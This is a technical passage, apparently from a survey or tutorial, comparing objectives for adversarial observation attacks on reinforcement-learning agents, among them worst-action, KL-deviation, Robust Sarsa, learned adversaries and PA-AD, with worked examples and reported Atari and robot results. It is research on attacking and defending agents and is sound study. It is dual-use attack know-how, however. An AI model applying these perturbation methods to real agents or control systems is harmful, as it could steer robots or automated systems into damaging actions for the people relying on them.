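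Some training methods, such as PPO, have only a critic V(s), which scores states and not actions. Zhang and colleagues adapted the critic attack to PPO by searching for the observation with the lowest V(s+δ), but an observation that scores low does not necessarily trigger a bad action. In tests on simulated walking robots, the attack reduced the average reward of an ordinarily trained Walker2d robot only from 4,620 to 4,589, and the Humanoid robot's reward rose slightly, from 5,271 to 5,495. The Robust Sarsa attack, described below, uses a separately trained critic that scores actions. It reduced the reward to 914 for Walker2d and 1,036 for Humanoid.

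### A smooth form of the lowest-value objective

Like the greedy action itself, Q(s, a(s+δ)) has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, and the softmax policy again supplies a smooth substitute:

L(s + δ) = Σ_a π(a | s + δ)·Q(s, a).

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* writes the objective in this form for victims that choose actions at random according to π. For a Q-network, it is an approximation. Only the probabilities depend on δ, and the values Q(s, a) are constants that the attacker computes once. The gradient is

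∇L = (1/T)·Σ_a π(a | s + δ)·[Q(s, a) − L(s + δ)]·∇Q(s + δ, a).

An attacker who lowers L by gradient descent therefore raises the network's scores for actions worth less than the current average and lowers the scores for actions worth more. Actions with higher probability get more weight.

With T = 1 in the four-action example, L starts at 4.77. Its derivative with respect to v is about 1.3, the sum of 1.48 from C, 0.42 from B and −0.60 from D. Because the derivative is positive, the attacker lowers v by the full 0.1. The Q-values on the altered input become 5.0 for A, 4.1 for B, 5.2 for C and −1.0 for D, so the victim takes C and loses 1.0, ten times the loss from the best-action objective.

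This result depends on the temperature. At T = 0.1, A and B hold almost all the probability, so C barely affects the gradient. The attacker raises v, which switches the agent from A to the slightly worse B. At T = 5, D has a probability of 0.14 and such a low value that it dominates the sum. The attacker again raises v and gets B, and even an exhaustive search for the lowest L would lead to B. The attacker should therefore try several temperatures and check each result by its value in the true state, as Pattanaik and colleagues do with their samples.

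### When the worst action is out of reach

D is the worst action in the example, worth only 1.0. To make D the greedy action, the attacker would have to raise v by more than 0.325, over three times the budget. An attacker using the worst-action objective still aims for D and raises v by 0.1, which increases D's softmax probability from 0.8% to 4.2%. This is a successful attack by the definition that Pattanaik and colleagues use, but the victim takes B and loses only 0.1.

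| What the attacker optimises (ε = 0.1, T = 1) | Change to the input | Victim takes | Loss in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low probability of A (best action) | v up | B | 0.1 |
| High probability of D (worst action) | v up | B | 0.1 |
| Low value of the action taken | v down | C | 1.0 |
| Low highest score on the altered input | u down | A | 0 |

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* claims that the worst-action and lowest-value objectives, which it calls MaxWorst and MinQ, are equivalent when the victim is deterministic. A victim that always takes its greedy action is deterministic, so the claim should hold for Q-networks. It equates two sets of solutions:

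argmin_δ Q(s, a(s+δ)) = argmax_δ P(victim takes a_w | s + δ).

The equivalence needs an extra condition, that the worst action, a_w, is reachable. For a deterministic victim, the probability on the right is either 0 or 1. If some permitted δ triggers a_w, and no other action has an equally low value, both sides contain exactly the changes that trigger a_w, so the equivalence holds. If no permitted δ triggers a_w, the probability is 0 for every δ, so the right side contains every permitted change, including no change at all. The left side contains only the changes that trigger the worst reachable action. In the example, the right side is the whole permitted range, while the left side is the part where v falls by more than 0.083.

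The claim is a step in the paper's proof that one-step attacks can miss the strongest attack. The conclusion still holds, because the proof needs only one counterexample, and that can be a case where the attack can make the network choose any action. The claim matters more for interpreting experiments. The attack labelled MinQ in the paper's Atari tests follows the gradient attack by Pattanaik and colleagues with ten iterations, which on a Q-network searches in the direction of the worst action. A weak MinQ result may therefore occur because the attack cannot make the network choose that action, not because the lowest-value objective is flawed.

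*Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines the worst possible altered observation as one that makes the victim take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. This assumes that some permitted observation can cause that action. In the example none can, so no observation counts as the worst, even though one permitted change clearly does more harm than another.

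With a larger budget, the comparison can reverse. At ε = 0.35, the attack can reach D, where the victim loses 4.0, and both exact objectives select it. The worst-action gradient leads directly to D, but gradient descent on L at T = 1 still begins by lowering v and ends at C, a local minimum.

A Q-network has at most 18 actions in Atari, so the attacker can avoid both failures by trying the actions one at a time. The attacker starts with the action that has the lowest Q(s, a), searches for a δ that gives it the highest score, and moves on to the next-lowest action if the search fails. In the example, the search for D fails and the search for C succeeds. This method takes up to 17 searches per observation. It can also miss actions, because a failed gradient search does not prove that no suitable δ exists.

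*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) estimates the worst case without searching for an altered image. It computes a lower and an upper bound on each action's score over all permitted inputs, and counts an action as possible if its upper bound is at least as high as every action's lower bound. Because the bounds can be loose, this may include actions that no permitted input would cause. At every step of the episode, the agent takes the possible action with the lowest score on the unaltered input. The total reward is called the Greedy Worst-Case Reward.

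The bounds can include actions that no single input can cause. In the example with ε = 0.1, A's score lies between 3 and 7 and D's between −3 and 5. D counts as possible because 5 is above 3 and above the lower bounds of B and C. But D scores 5 only when u is high, and a high u raises A's score to 7. Computing the bounds separately for each action leaves out this link, so the test would count a loss of 4.0 that no attacker could cause. Since trying the actions one at a time underestimates what is reachable and the bounds overestimate it, the attacker can be sure of the worst action if both methods give the same one.

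### Whose Q-values to trust

The best-action objective uses the victim's Q-values only to identify the greedy action and to supply a gradient. The objectives in this section also use the values of bad actions, which are less reliable. A trained agent seldom takes actions it rates very low, so its training data contain fewer corrections to their values. If the victim wrongly rates a harmless action lowest, the attacker will aim for that action.

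"Worst" is also ambiguous, as *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out, because a Q-value depends on how the agent plays afterwards. In a made-up game modelled on that paper's counterexample, the first of two decisions leads left or right. On the left, the second decision earns 10 or 0, and on the right it earns 8 or 6. A victim that plays well from then on gets 10 on the left and 8 on the right, so by its own Q-values "right" is the worse first action. Those Q-values are only accurate if the attack stops after the first decision. If the attacker can also control the second decision, the victim gets 0 on the left and 6 on the right, so "left" is worse.

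An attacker can train a critic that drops this assumption. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) does so as part of a defence. It uses output bounds to list the actions an attacker might trigger in the next state s′ and picks the one to which its critic, written Q_w here, gives the lowest value. Calling that action â, it trains the critic towards

r + γ·Q_w(s′, â).

In the two-decision game, this critic would learn a value of 0 for "left" and 6 for "right". Its values may be too pessimistic because the bounds used to compute them are loose.

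Zhang and colleagues trained a separate critic for a different reason. They wanted to test PPO and DDPG agents, and objected to relying on the critic left over from training because a poorly trained critic gives the attacker bad directions, and a weak attack makes the agent look robust. The agent doesn't use the critic from training when it acts, and PPO's critic doesn't score actions. Their Robust Sarsa attack instead learns a critic by watching the finished agent play.

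Sarsa is a standard learning method named after the data it uses: state, action, reward, next state, next action. The attacker records these as (s, a, r, s′, a′) and adjusts the critic to minimise

Σ [r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]² + λ·Σ max_{â ∈ B(a)} [Q(s, â) − Q(s, a)]².

The first sum trains the critic to predict the reward the agent will receive. It uses the agent's actual next action a′, whereas Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimated value. In the second sum, B(a) is a small set of actions close to a, for instance within 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. This term penalises a critic whose value changes sharply when the action changes slightly. The weight λ balances the two sums. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ and kept the one that gave the strongest attack.

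The second term usually strengthened the attack. On the Hopper robot, the attack reduced the ordinary PPO agent's reward to 779 with the term and 2,757 without it. For a DDPG agent balancing an inverted pendulum, the attack cut the reward from its normal 1,000 to 92 with the term, but did not lower it without the term. The ordinary Humanoid agent was an exception, with a lower reward without the term (716) than with it (1,036).

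The term addresses a problem that arises only with continuous actions. There the attacker's gradient runs through the critic, (∂Q/∂a)·(∂a/∂s), so spurious bumps in the critic can give the wrong slope and send the attack in the wrong direction. With a Q-network, the values Q(s, a) enter L as fixed weights and the gradient runs only through the softmax of the victim's own scores, so the critic's values must be right but its slope doesn't matter. The term would also be zero, because discrete actions such as "up" and "down" have no actions in between and the set B(a) would contain only a itself.

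Zhang and colleagues attacked their Atari Q-networks with the best-action objective and did not use either objective in this section. The Sarsa part of the method could still supply the values Q(s, a) for a lowest-value attack, which would help if the victim's own estimates are poor. But a Q-network that always plays greedily takes only one action in each state, so recordings of its play contain almost no evidence about the others. The attacker would have to make it take other actions occasionally while collecting the data.

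## Objectives that push the output as far as possible from its normal value

The worst-action and lowest-value objectives rely on Q-values for actions the victim rarely takes, and those values may be wrong. The largest-deviation objective does without a ranking of the actions. The attacker stores the network's output for the unaltered observation and looks for the permitted change that moves the output furthest from it:

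J(s + δ) = D(output for s, output for s + δ).

Researchers call this objective MaxDiff or maximal action difference. The attacker needs only a distance D, with no label or critic. However, J does not distinguish harmful changes in the output from harmless ones.

### Ways of measuring the distance

The output can be the Q-values themselves or the softmax policy π computed from them. Write Δ_a = Q(s+δ, a) − Q(s, a) for the change in the Q-value of action a. Three distances are easy to compute for a Q-network:

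- The Euclidean distance between the two lists of Q-values is √(Σ_a Δ_a²).
- The total variation between the two softmax policies is ½·Σ_a |π(a|s) − π(a|s+δ)|. It is the amount of probability that moves from some actions to others, and it lies between 0 and 1.
- The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ_a π(a|s)·log[π(a|s)/π(a|s+δ)]. It is large when an action that used to be likely becomes unlikely.

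For softmax policies at temperature T, the KL divergence works out to

KL = log Σ_a π(a|s)·exp(Δ_a/T) − (1/T)·Σ_a π(a|s)·Δ_a.

If all Q-values rise by the same amount, the two terms cancel and the KL divergence is zero. For small changes, the divergence is approximately the variance of Δ_a across actions, weighted by the softmax probabilities and divided by 2T². The KL divergence therefore measures how unequally the Q-values change, while the Euclidean distance also includes any change common to all of them.

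Replacing π(·|s) in the definition of the KL objective with a policy that always takes the greedy action gives −log π(a*|s+δ), the best-action objective that Huang and colleagues maximise. The KL objective is therefore the same loss with a soft label, spread over all the actions, instead of a hard one.

### The maximal action difference attack

Zhang and colleagues designed the attack for agents with continuous actions, trained by PPO or DDPG. Their PPO agents output a mean action μ(s) and add Gaussian noise whose covariance Σ is the same in every state. The KL divergence between two such policies is

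½·(μ(s) − μ(s+δ))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(s) − μ(s+δ)),

the squared difference between the mean actions, measured relative to the agent's own noise. DDPG agents act without noise, so for them the attacker sets Σ to the identity and maximises the plain squared distance between two actions.

The procedure takes K steps of size η:

1. Start at the unaltered observation, s⁰ = s, and store π(·|s).
2. Compute the gradient of −KL at the current input.
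3. Add independent Gaussian noise to every entry of the gradient, with standard deviation √(2/(βη)). A larger β means less noise.
4. Under an ℓ∞ budget, keep only the sign of each entry.
5. Move the input by η against these signs, which raises the KL divergence wherever the gradient outweighs the noise.
6. Clip the result to the permitted range and return to step 2.

Gradient descent with added noise of this kind is called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics.

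The same steps work on a Q-network if the attacker replaces the Gaussian policies with softmax ones. Zhang and colleagues did not try this on their own Q-networks. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* tested the KL attack on Q-networks in seven Atari games, and in all seven it did less damage than the best-action objective.

### Why the search needs noise

The gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the altered input is

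∇KL = (1/T)·Σ_a [π(a|s+δ) − π(a|s)]·∇Q(s+δ, a).

At δ = 0 every bracket is zero, and so is the gradient, because the unaltered observation minimises the distance. The fast gradient sign method multiplies ε by the sign of zero and returns the original observation. Projected gradient descent started from the same point never moves, however many steps it takes. The squared Euclidean distance has the same problem, while total variation and the unsquared Euclidean distance have a sharp corner at δ = 0 and so no gradient there. With the hard label of the best-action objective, the bracket for the greedy action is π(a*|s) − 1, which is not zero unless the softmax has saturated.

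The gradient is zero at s, so attacks usually start from a random point inside the permitted set. Zhang and colleagues start at s, where the noise alone decides the first step. Each entry moves up or down by η at random, which amounts to a random start.

Random noise moves the search away from the minimum at δ = 0, but not necessarily towards the largest deviation. If the Q-values are linear in the input, the KL divergence is a convex, bowl-shaped function of δ. A gradient method increases the divergence from wherever it starts and stops at the edge of the budget, even if the divergence is larger at the opposite edge. An attacker who wants the largest deviation should therefore run the search from several starting points and compare the results.

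### The bound behind the objective

Zhang and colleagues derived the attack from a theorem about lost value. Let V(s) be the victim's expected discounted return from state s without an attack, and Ṽ(s) its return under the strongest observation attack. Then

max_s [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α · max_s max_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)),

where TV is the total variation, B(s) is the set of permitted observations, and

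α = 2·[1 + γ/(1−γ)²]·max|R|.

For γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2·(1 + 9,900) = 19,802.

A rough argument shows where a number of this size comes from. An altered observation changes the victim's choice with a probability of at most TV. A different choice costs at most the gap between the best and worst possible returns, 100 − (−100) = 200. Discounting makes about 1/(1−γ) = 100 decisions count. The product is 20,000·TV. (The published constant is about 1% too small when TV is tiny. In a made-up environment where one wrong choice turns a steady reward of 1 into a permanent −1, a total variation of 0.00001 costs 0.1998, and the formula allows only 0.1980.)

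No victim in this setting can lose more than 200, so the theorem's bound of 19,802·TV is uninformative once the total variation (TV) exceeds about 0.01. Total variation is hard to compute for most continuous policies, so Zhang and colleagues bound it by √(KL/2). With that substitution, the guarantee stops being informative at a KL divergence of about 0.0002.

The bound is even less informative for a greedy victim. As Zhang and colleagues note, its total variation is 0 if the greedy action stays the same and 1 if it changes. If no permitted input change alters the action in any state, the victim loses nothing; otherwise, the bound is 19,802. An attacker cannot use the softmax policy's total variation in the theorem instead, because the victim does not follow that policy.

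Even a much tighter bound would not justify the attack. An upper limit on harm means that small deviations do little damage, which is useful to a defender, and Zhang and colleagues penalise the same kind of deviation when they train robust agents. But large deviations may do little damage too. In Pong, for example, each action has a duplicate, so an attacker could make a greedy player swap every action for its duplicate. The total variation would be 1 at every decision, and the score would not change.

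*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that, among all the policies an attacker can turn the victim's policy into, a most damaging one always lies on the outer boundary, where the attacker cannot push any further in the same direction. For a single decision, this follows because the expected value Σ_a π(a)·Q(s, a) is linear in the probabilities. Moving the policy twice as far in any direction doubles the change in expected value, whether that change harms or helps the victim. The theorem therefore supports using the whole perturbation budget once the attacker has the right direction. The largest-deviation objective instead picks the direction in which the policy can move furthest, even if that direction favours the victim.

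### Deviation in the four-action example

In the four-action example, input u shifts all the Q-values equally and only input v can change their ranking. With ε = 0.1 and T = 1, the distances are as follows.

| Change to the input | Euclidean distance | Total variation | KL divergence | Victim takes | Loss in the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u up or down by 0.1 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | A | 0 |
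| v up by 0.1 | 2.47 | 0.256 | 0.213 | B | 0.1 |
| v down by 0.1 | 2.47 | 0.304 | 0.277 | C | 1.0 |
| v down by 0.08 | 1.97 | 0.233 | 0.175 | A | 0 |
| v up by 0.013 | 0.32 | 0.036 | 0.004 | B | 0.1 |

Changing u moves the output further in Euclidean distance than changing v does, but it can never alter the victim's choice. This doesn't weaken the attack under the ℓ∞ budget, because the attacker can change both inputs fully, and moving them in the same direction gives the largest distance, 5.34. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, changing u more leaves less of the budget for v. The change that maximises distance then uses nearly all of the budget on u and moves v by only 0.028. Raising both inputs still makes the victim choose B, but lowering both leaves it on A, even though using the same budget on v alone would make it choose C.

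The same common shift can occur in Atari when an input change makes the position look better or worse overall, moving all the Q-values together. An attacker can remove the shift by subtracting each list's average Q-value from its entries before measuring the distance. A common shift doesn't change the softmax output, which is why u scores zero in the other two columns.

Subtracting the average does not make the objective favour the harmful direction. In a linear model, reversing δ reverses the sign of every Δ_a, which leaves the Euclidean distance unchanged. Raising both inputs and lowering both therefore score equally, although one makes the victim lose 0.1 and the other 1.0. The random starting point determines which one the attacker gets. In a real network, curvature will usually make the two distances differ, but there is no reason to expect the more harmful change to have the larger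 one.

The KL divergence is not symmetric, and here it is 0.277 when v is lowered and 0.213 when v is raised. An attacker who compares both ends of the range therefore lowers v, which makes the agent choose C, the most harmful action within reach. The lowest-value objective also leads to C, but the KL objective does not take C's value into account. Most of the 0.277 comes from the drop in B's probability from 0.39 to 0.15, and C becomes the greedy action as a side effect.

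Changing only the temperature can undo this success. At T = 0.1, the divergence is 4.54 if the attacker raises v and 3.96 if it lowers v. At T = 5, the divergences are 0.0214 and 0.0210. The attacker therefore raises v at both temperatures and gets B. This is expected at T = 0.1 because a low temperature turns the soft label into the hard label of the best-action objective, which also leads to B.

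In the last two rows of the table, lowering v by 0.08 produces a KL divergence of 0.175 but leaves the victim on A, while raising v by 0.013 changes the action with a divergence of only 0.004. The softmax policy changes smoothly through the point where the greedy action switches, so the divergence does not jump when the action changes.

Maximising deviation can strengthen the victim's original choice. Suppose six actions have almost equal Q-values, the greedy one leads by 0.1, and the attacker can change only that action's Q-value, by up to 1 up or down. Lowering it would change the victim's action and give a KL divergence of 0.060. Raising it would give 0.090, because the greedy action starts with a probability of only 0.18 and has more room to rise than to fall. An attacker who maximises deviation therefore raises it, which widens the greedy action's lead and leaves the victim's decision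 unchanged.

### Other distances between policies

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, proposed the Bhattacharyya distance. For a finite set of actions it is

−log Σ_a √(π(a|s)·π(a|s+δ)),

which grows as the two policies overlap less. They call their attack distribution-aware projected gradient descent, or DAPGD. It begins with a small random displacement, which gets round the zero gradient, and then takes 50 or 100 signed gradient steps.

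The argument against attacks on a single action concerns continuous control. If an attacker pushes a car away from one steering angle, the car can choose a nearby angle and drive almost unaffected. An attack on the whole distribution also changes the probabilities of nearby angles. A Q-network for Atari has no neighbouring actions in this sense, so the argument applies only in states where several actions are about equally good.

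Duan and colleagues tested the attack on agents trained with TRPO to drive a simulated car in three navigation tasks. They did not attack any Q-networks or include the maximal action difference attack among their seven baselines. DAPGD gave the lowest reward in every task:

| Task | No attack | Best other attack | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
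| Button | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

In the reported results, DAPGD reduced the reward by 18.67% more than the best baseline on average. Most of that average advantage comes from Button, where it was 45%, compared with 6.5% in Goal and 4.8% in Circle. In Goal, the difference between the two attacks is smaller than the standard deviation of either.

They also replaced the Bhattacharyya distance with the KL divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL) and the 2-Wasserstein distance. In Button, the only task they show results for, the Bhattacharyya distance gave the lowest reward at every number of steps.

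On a Q-network with a small budget, the choice between Bhattacharyya and KL should matter little. For small changes, the Bhattacharyya distance is about a quarter of the KL divergence, so their gradients point in nearly the same direction. In the four-action example, the Bhattacharyya distance is also larger for lowering v (0.072) than for raising it (0.049). The Wasserstein distance is harder to apply to a Q-network because it requires a distance between actions, which is obvious for two steering angles but not for "fire" and "left".

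### How deviation relates to lost reward

Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with random noise and their critic-based Robust Sarsa attack on ordinarily trained PPO robots. All attacks on a given robot had the same budget.

| Robot | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
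| Humanoid | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Humanoid, the maximal action difference attack did nearly as much damage as the critic-based attack. On Walker2d, it did no more damage than random noise, although Robust Sarsa ruined the robot's walk with the same budget. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* repeated the comparison on four robots trained with PPO, and Robust Sarsa again did more damage on all four. On Ant, for instance, maximal action difference cut the reward from 5,687 to 1,759, while Robust Sarsa cut it to 268.

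Zhang and colleagues also combined the two attacks by minimising a weighted sum of the critic's value and the negative KL divergence. They tried several weights and reported the strongest result. The combined attack lowered reward to 734 on Hopper and 884 on Humanoid, further than either attack did alone, but it was slightly weaker than Robust Sarsa on Walker2d. Deviation may be more useful as an addition to a value-based objective than as a replacement for one.

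The Walker2d result could mean either that the attack moved the actions a long way in a harmless direction or that the noisy search failed to move them far. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing both the rewards and how far the policy moved.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured both. The victim was DreamerV3, an agent that combines each new frame with a memory of earlier ones and chooses actions from the resulting internal state; it is not a Q-network. They allowed changes of up to 24 grey levels and recorded the KL divergence between the agent's action distributions with and without the attack.

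In a walking task, attacks could move the policy far from its normal output and still do little harm if they moved it in the wrong direction. Maximal action difference and DAPGD moved the policy almost equally far, with KL divergences of 0.753 and 0.775, but the first lowered the reward by 1.84% and the second by 18.79%. The gap in lost reward was wider between two variants of Wang and colleagues' own attack. One variant replaced the attack's usual objective, a low value from the agent's critic, with a low prediction of the next reward. It produced a KL divergence of 1.054 but lowered the reward by only 4.84%. The other kept the critic but did not smooth the changes over time, and it lowered the reward by 26.84% with a smaller divergence of 0.798.

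Deviation predicted the drop in score much better in Pong, where a larger KL divergence nearly always went with a lower score across the six attacks that Wang and colleagues compared. Maximal action difference produced the second-largest divergence and the second-largest drop in score, from 21 to 7, while DAPGD reduced the score only to 19. The two attacks ranked in the opposite order in the walking task, so neither distance is reliably the better one to maximise. Each figure is an average over only five episodes.

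Wang and colleagues also plotted the agent's action scores for individual decisions in Pong. At one of the three moments they show, a rival attack had visibly changed the scores, but the agent still chose the same action.

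## Objectives that plan over the episode

Each objective so far measures an input change by its effect on one decision, but what matters is how much the change reduces the return over the whole episode. A game with two states shows how much these two effects can differ. In the first state, the victim can stop and collect 5, or go on and collect nothing yet. In the second, it chooses between a reward of 10 and a reward of 0, and the game ends. Without discounting, a well-trained victim gives "go on" a Q-value of 10 and "stop" a Q-value of 5, so it goes on and takes the 10.

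Suppose the budget lets the attacker trigger either action in either state. Every one-step objective leads to "stop" in the first state, because it is the only alternative to the greedy action and has the lowest Q-value. The victim then ends the episode with a reward of 5. An attacker who plans ahead leaves the first observation unchanged so that the victim goes on, then alters the second observation so that the victim takes the reward of 0.

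The one-step attacker errs because it relies on the victim's Q-value for "go on", which doesn't account for later attacks. Planning can also fail if the attacker lets the victim go on but the budget is too small to trigger the 0 in the second state. The victim then gets 10, and stopping it at 5 would have done the most harm. The best change to make now depends on what the attacker can do later.

### What the proofs establish

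*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* proves that the best-action objective can fail in a game of this shape. The victim in the proof acts at random with fixed probabilities, and the attacker can shift the probabilities in each state by a limited amount. Say the victim goes on with probability 0.9 and then takes the 10 with probability 0.9, and the attacker can shift the first probability by 0.1 and the second by 0.6. In the second state, the attacker cuts the chance of the 10 to 0.3, so going on is now worth 3, less than the 5 for stopping. The best-action objective still calls for less going on in the first state. It lowers that probability to 0.8, and the victim expects 0.8·3 + 0.2·5 = 3.4. Raising the probability to 1 would have left it with 3. (One condition in the printed proof has the smaller of the two second-state rewards where the larger should be. The argument works once this is corrected.)

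In that game, every solution of the best-action objective falls short of the strongest attack. The results for the other three objectives are weaker, and say only that some solutions fall short:

- For the worst-action objective, one proof uses a game like the left-or-right one described earlier, where the move with the lower Q-value leads away from the trap. A second proof assumes that the attacker knows which action is worst under the worst possible play. Take a single state with rewards of 10, 5 and 0. An attacker who raises the probability of the 0 by 0.1 costs the victim 1 by taking that probability from the 10, but only 0.5 by taking it from the 5. The objective scores both changes equally.
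- The lowest-value objective fails in the same branching game, because it uses the same Q-values.
- For the largest-deviation objective, the proof returns to the two-state game. Moving the first probability up by 0.1 or down by 0.1 gives the same total variation, so an attacker may find the more harmful direction by luck.

These existence proofs each need only one environment in which the objective fails, so they don't show how common such environments are among real games.

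*Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a similar example on a grid, with a reward of +1 in one cell and −1 in another. The best and worst routes pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attacker who discourages the victim's preferred action in every state therefore keeps it away from the −1 as well as the +1.

### The Bellman equation for the strongest attack

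Let A(s) be the set of actions that the attacker can trigger in the true state s within the budget. It always contains the greedy action, which the attacker gets by changing nothing. Let W(s) be the lowest expected discounted return to which any attacker can hold the victim from s onwards. Then

W(s) = min_{a ∈ A(s)} E[ r + γ·W(s′) ].

*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* gives the equation for victims that act at random, with a minimum over all the action distributions the attacker can produce. The version here is the special case of a greedy victim. It has the same form as the equation for Q*, but takes a minimum over reachable actions instead of a maximum over all actions. In the two-state game, W is min(10, 0) = 0 in the second state and min(5, γ·0) = 0 in the first, where "go on" gives the minimum.

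The altered image does not appear in the equation. Two images that trigger the same action lead to the same reward and the same next state, so they are equally good for the attacker. Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, derive the same fact in terms of Q-values. The attacker's value for showing an image is the negative of the value, under attack, of the action the image triggers.

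The lowest-value objective takes the same minimum but replaces W(s′) with the victim's normal value V(s′). *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls this a pessimistic assumption, because it assumes the rest of the attack has no effect. The optimistic alternative uses the value of the worst possible play from s′ onwards. W always lies between these two values. It equals the value of the worst possible play when the attacker can trigger every action in every state, and V when the attacker can trigger only greedy actions.

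Which extreme is closer to the truth depends on the network and the budget. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* reports a small test in Pong, where each target action was picked at random from those the deep Q-network had not chosen. The attack ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.005, or about 1.3 grey levels. The network took the target action every time, while the same procedure succeeded on only 15% of attempts against an image classifier of similar architecture. This small budget seems to give the attacker nearly complete control of an ordinary Pong network, so the optimistic assumption is close to the truth there. The assumption is much less safe for a network trained to resist attacks.

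The equation describes a reinforcement-learning problem in which the attacker is the agent. The victim's weights are fixed, so the victim and the game together behave like one environment. The attacker observes the true state, its action is the altered observation, and its reward is −r. Combining the victim and the game this way also assumes that the victim has no memory. If the victim's choice depends on earlier observations, the attacker has to keep track of the victim's memory too.

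For a small game with known rules, the attacker can solve the equation by starting with any guess for W and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Russo and Proutiere compared the optimal attack with one-step attacks on a 6 × 6 grid. The agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches one of two opposite corners, and the attacker may show it a neighbouring cell instead of its own. The optimal attack kept the agent from ever reaching a goal from 27 of the 34 non-goal cells, compared with 26 for their version of the worst-action attack and 10 for their version of the best-action attack. When a wrong move also takes the agent further from the goal, a one-step objective chosen to cause harm can be very close to optimal.

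### Learning to output an altered observation

Atari has far too many possible screens to list for this calculation, and the attacker doesn't know A(s) for certain. The attacker therefore has to learn from play.

Russo and Proutiere trained an attacking network with DDPG, which suits the problem because it outputs continuous values instead of choosing from a fixed set of actions. The last layer shrinks any change longer than ε to keep it within the ℓ2 budget. They trained at ε = 0.05 and tested other budgets by altering only that layer. In the attack's basic form, the attacker needs to see only the true states and the rewards, not the victim's weights or Q-values.

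One of their tests was a deep Q-network playing Mountain Car, where the agent loses 1 per step until the car is up the hill, and an episode ends at −200 at the latest. The average rewards over 500 episodes at ε = 0.05 were:

| Attack on Mountain Car | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | −103.4 |
| One-step gradient attack | −134.6 |
| Learned attack | −163.2 |
| Learned attack with gradient-guided exploration | −173.6 |

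The last row does use the victim's policy. During training, the attacker has to try random changes to find useful ones. In a random 35% of steps, Russo and Proutiere mixed this noise with the gradient towards the victim's least likely action, giving the gradient more weight in states where the victim strongly preferred one action to another. They limited the mixing because an attacker who always follows that gradient ends up with a one-step attack again. The benefit depended heavily on the parameter settings.

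For Pong, the experiment replaced images with four numbers extracted from the screen: the two coordinates of the ball and the heights of the two paddles. The attacker could shift one of these numbers by one pixel, which leaves so few options that an ordinary deep Q-network can learn the attack. After 500 episodes of training, the victim's score had fallen from the maximum to nearly the lowest possible. However, someone has to design such features by hand for every game, and moving a paddle by one pixel is a different kind of change from faintly altering all pixels.

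Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, trained an attacker end to end without hand-made features. In their formal version, the attacker chooses a complete observation as its action and receives a large penalty if that observation is outside the permitted set. In practice, their network outputs a change to the observation, and a projection brings the result back within the budget. They treat the victim as part of the environment, so they need neither its weights nor its gradients.

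They also show that this kind of attack does not depend on flaws in neural networks. On a small grid with a goal worth +1 and traps worth −1, they computed the agent's best policy exactly and stored it in a table. An attacker who could make the agent see a neighbouring cell instead of its own still made it walk into a trap repeatedly. On the simulated Ant and HalfCheetah robots, the earlier Robust Sarsa attack made the agent stop moving, leaving it with less than a tenth of its normal reward. The learned attacker made it run backwards, for a large negative reward. Stopping the robot already keeps it from taking its best action, so the extra damage comes from steering it towards something worse.

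The end-to-end attacker is hard to train when the victim's input is large, because it has to output a change for every number in that input. An Ant observation has 111 numbers, but an Atari input has 28,224, and the attacking network has to find by trial and error which combinations of changes affect the victim's action. Most random combinations have no effect, so the attacker learns nothing from them. In the Atari tests in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, this attacker did about as little damage as random noise.

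An end-to-end attacker can be hard to train even when the input is small. In Mountain Car, where an observation has only two numbers, the same paper's attacker reduced a deep Q-network's reward only to −128, although −200 was possible. Rewards in that game are nearly the same whatever the agent does until the car reaches the top. On the Walker robot, only one of 216 settings of the training parameters produced an end-to-end attacker that reduced the reward to between 1,000 and 2,000. Most left it between 4,000 and 4,500, close to normal. A learned attacker can therefore do poorly because it was trained badly, even if the victim is not robust.

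### A director that names the action

The altered image matters only through the action it triggers, so the attacker can split the problem in two. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* does this with a method it calls Policy Adversarial Actor Director, or PA-AD. Against a greedy victim, each step of the game goes as follows:

1. A trained network, the director, receives the true observation s and names a target action â.
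2. A gradient calculation, the actor, looks for the permitted observation s̃ that maximises the margin π(â | s̃) − max_{a ≠ â} π(a | s̃).
3. The victim receives s̃ and takes its greedy action, and the game moves on from the true state.
4. The director stores s, â, the negative of the victim's reward and the next state, and any reinforcement-learning algorithm can use these records to improve it.

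In Atari, the director chooses from at most 18 actions, so its learning problem is far smaller than that of a network that outputs a whole image. The actor needs no training because it computes the pixel changes from the victim's gradient, but this requires the attacker to know the victim's weights.

The margin is positive exactly when the victim takes the target action. If some permitted observation triggers â, the largest margin is positive, so a perfect actor will also trigger â. The director can therefore get any action in A(s) by choosing it as the target. If it chooses an action that cannot be reached, the victim takes another action and the director learns from the resulting reward, so it doesn't need a list of the reachable actions. The paper proves that with a perfect actor and a fully trained director, the resulting attack is as strong as any possible.

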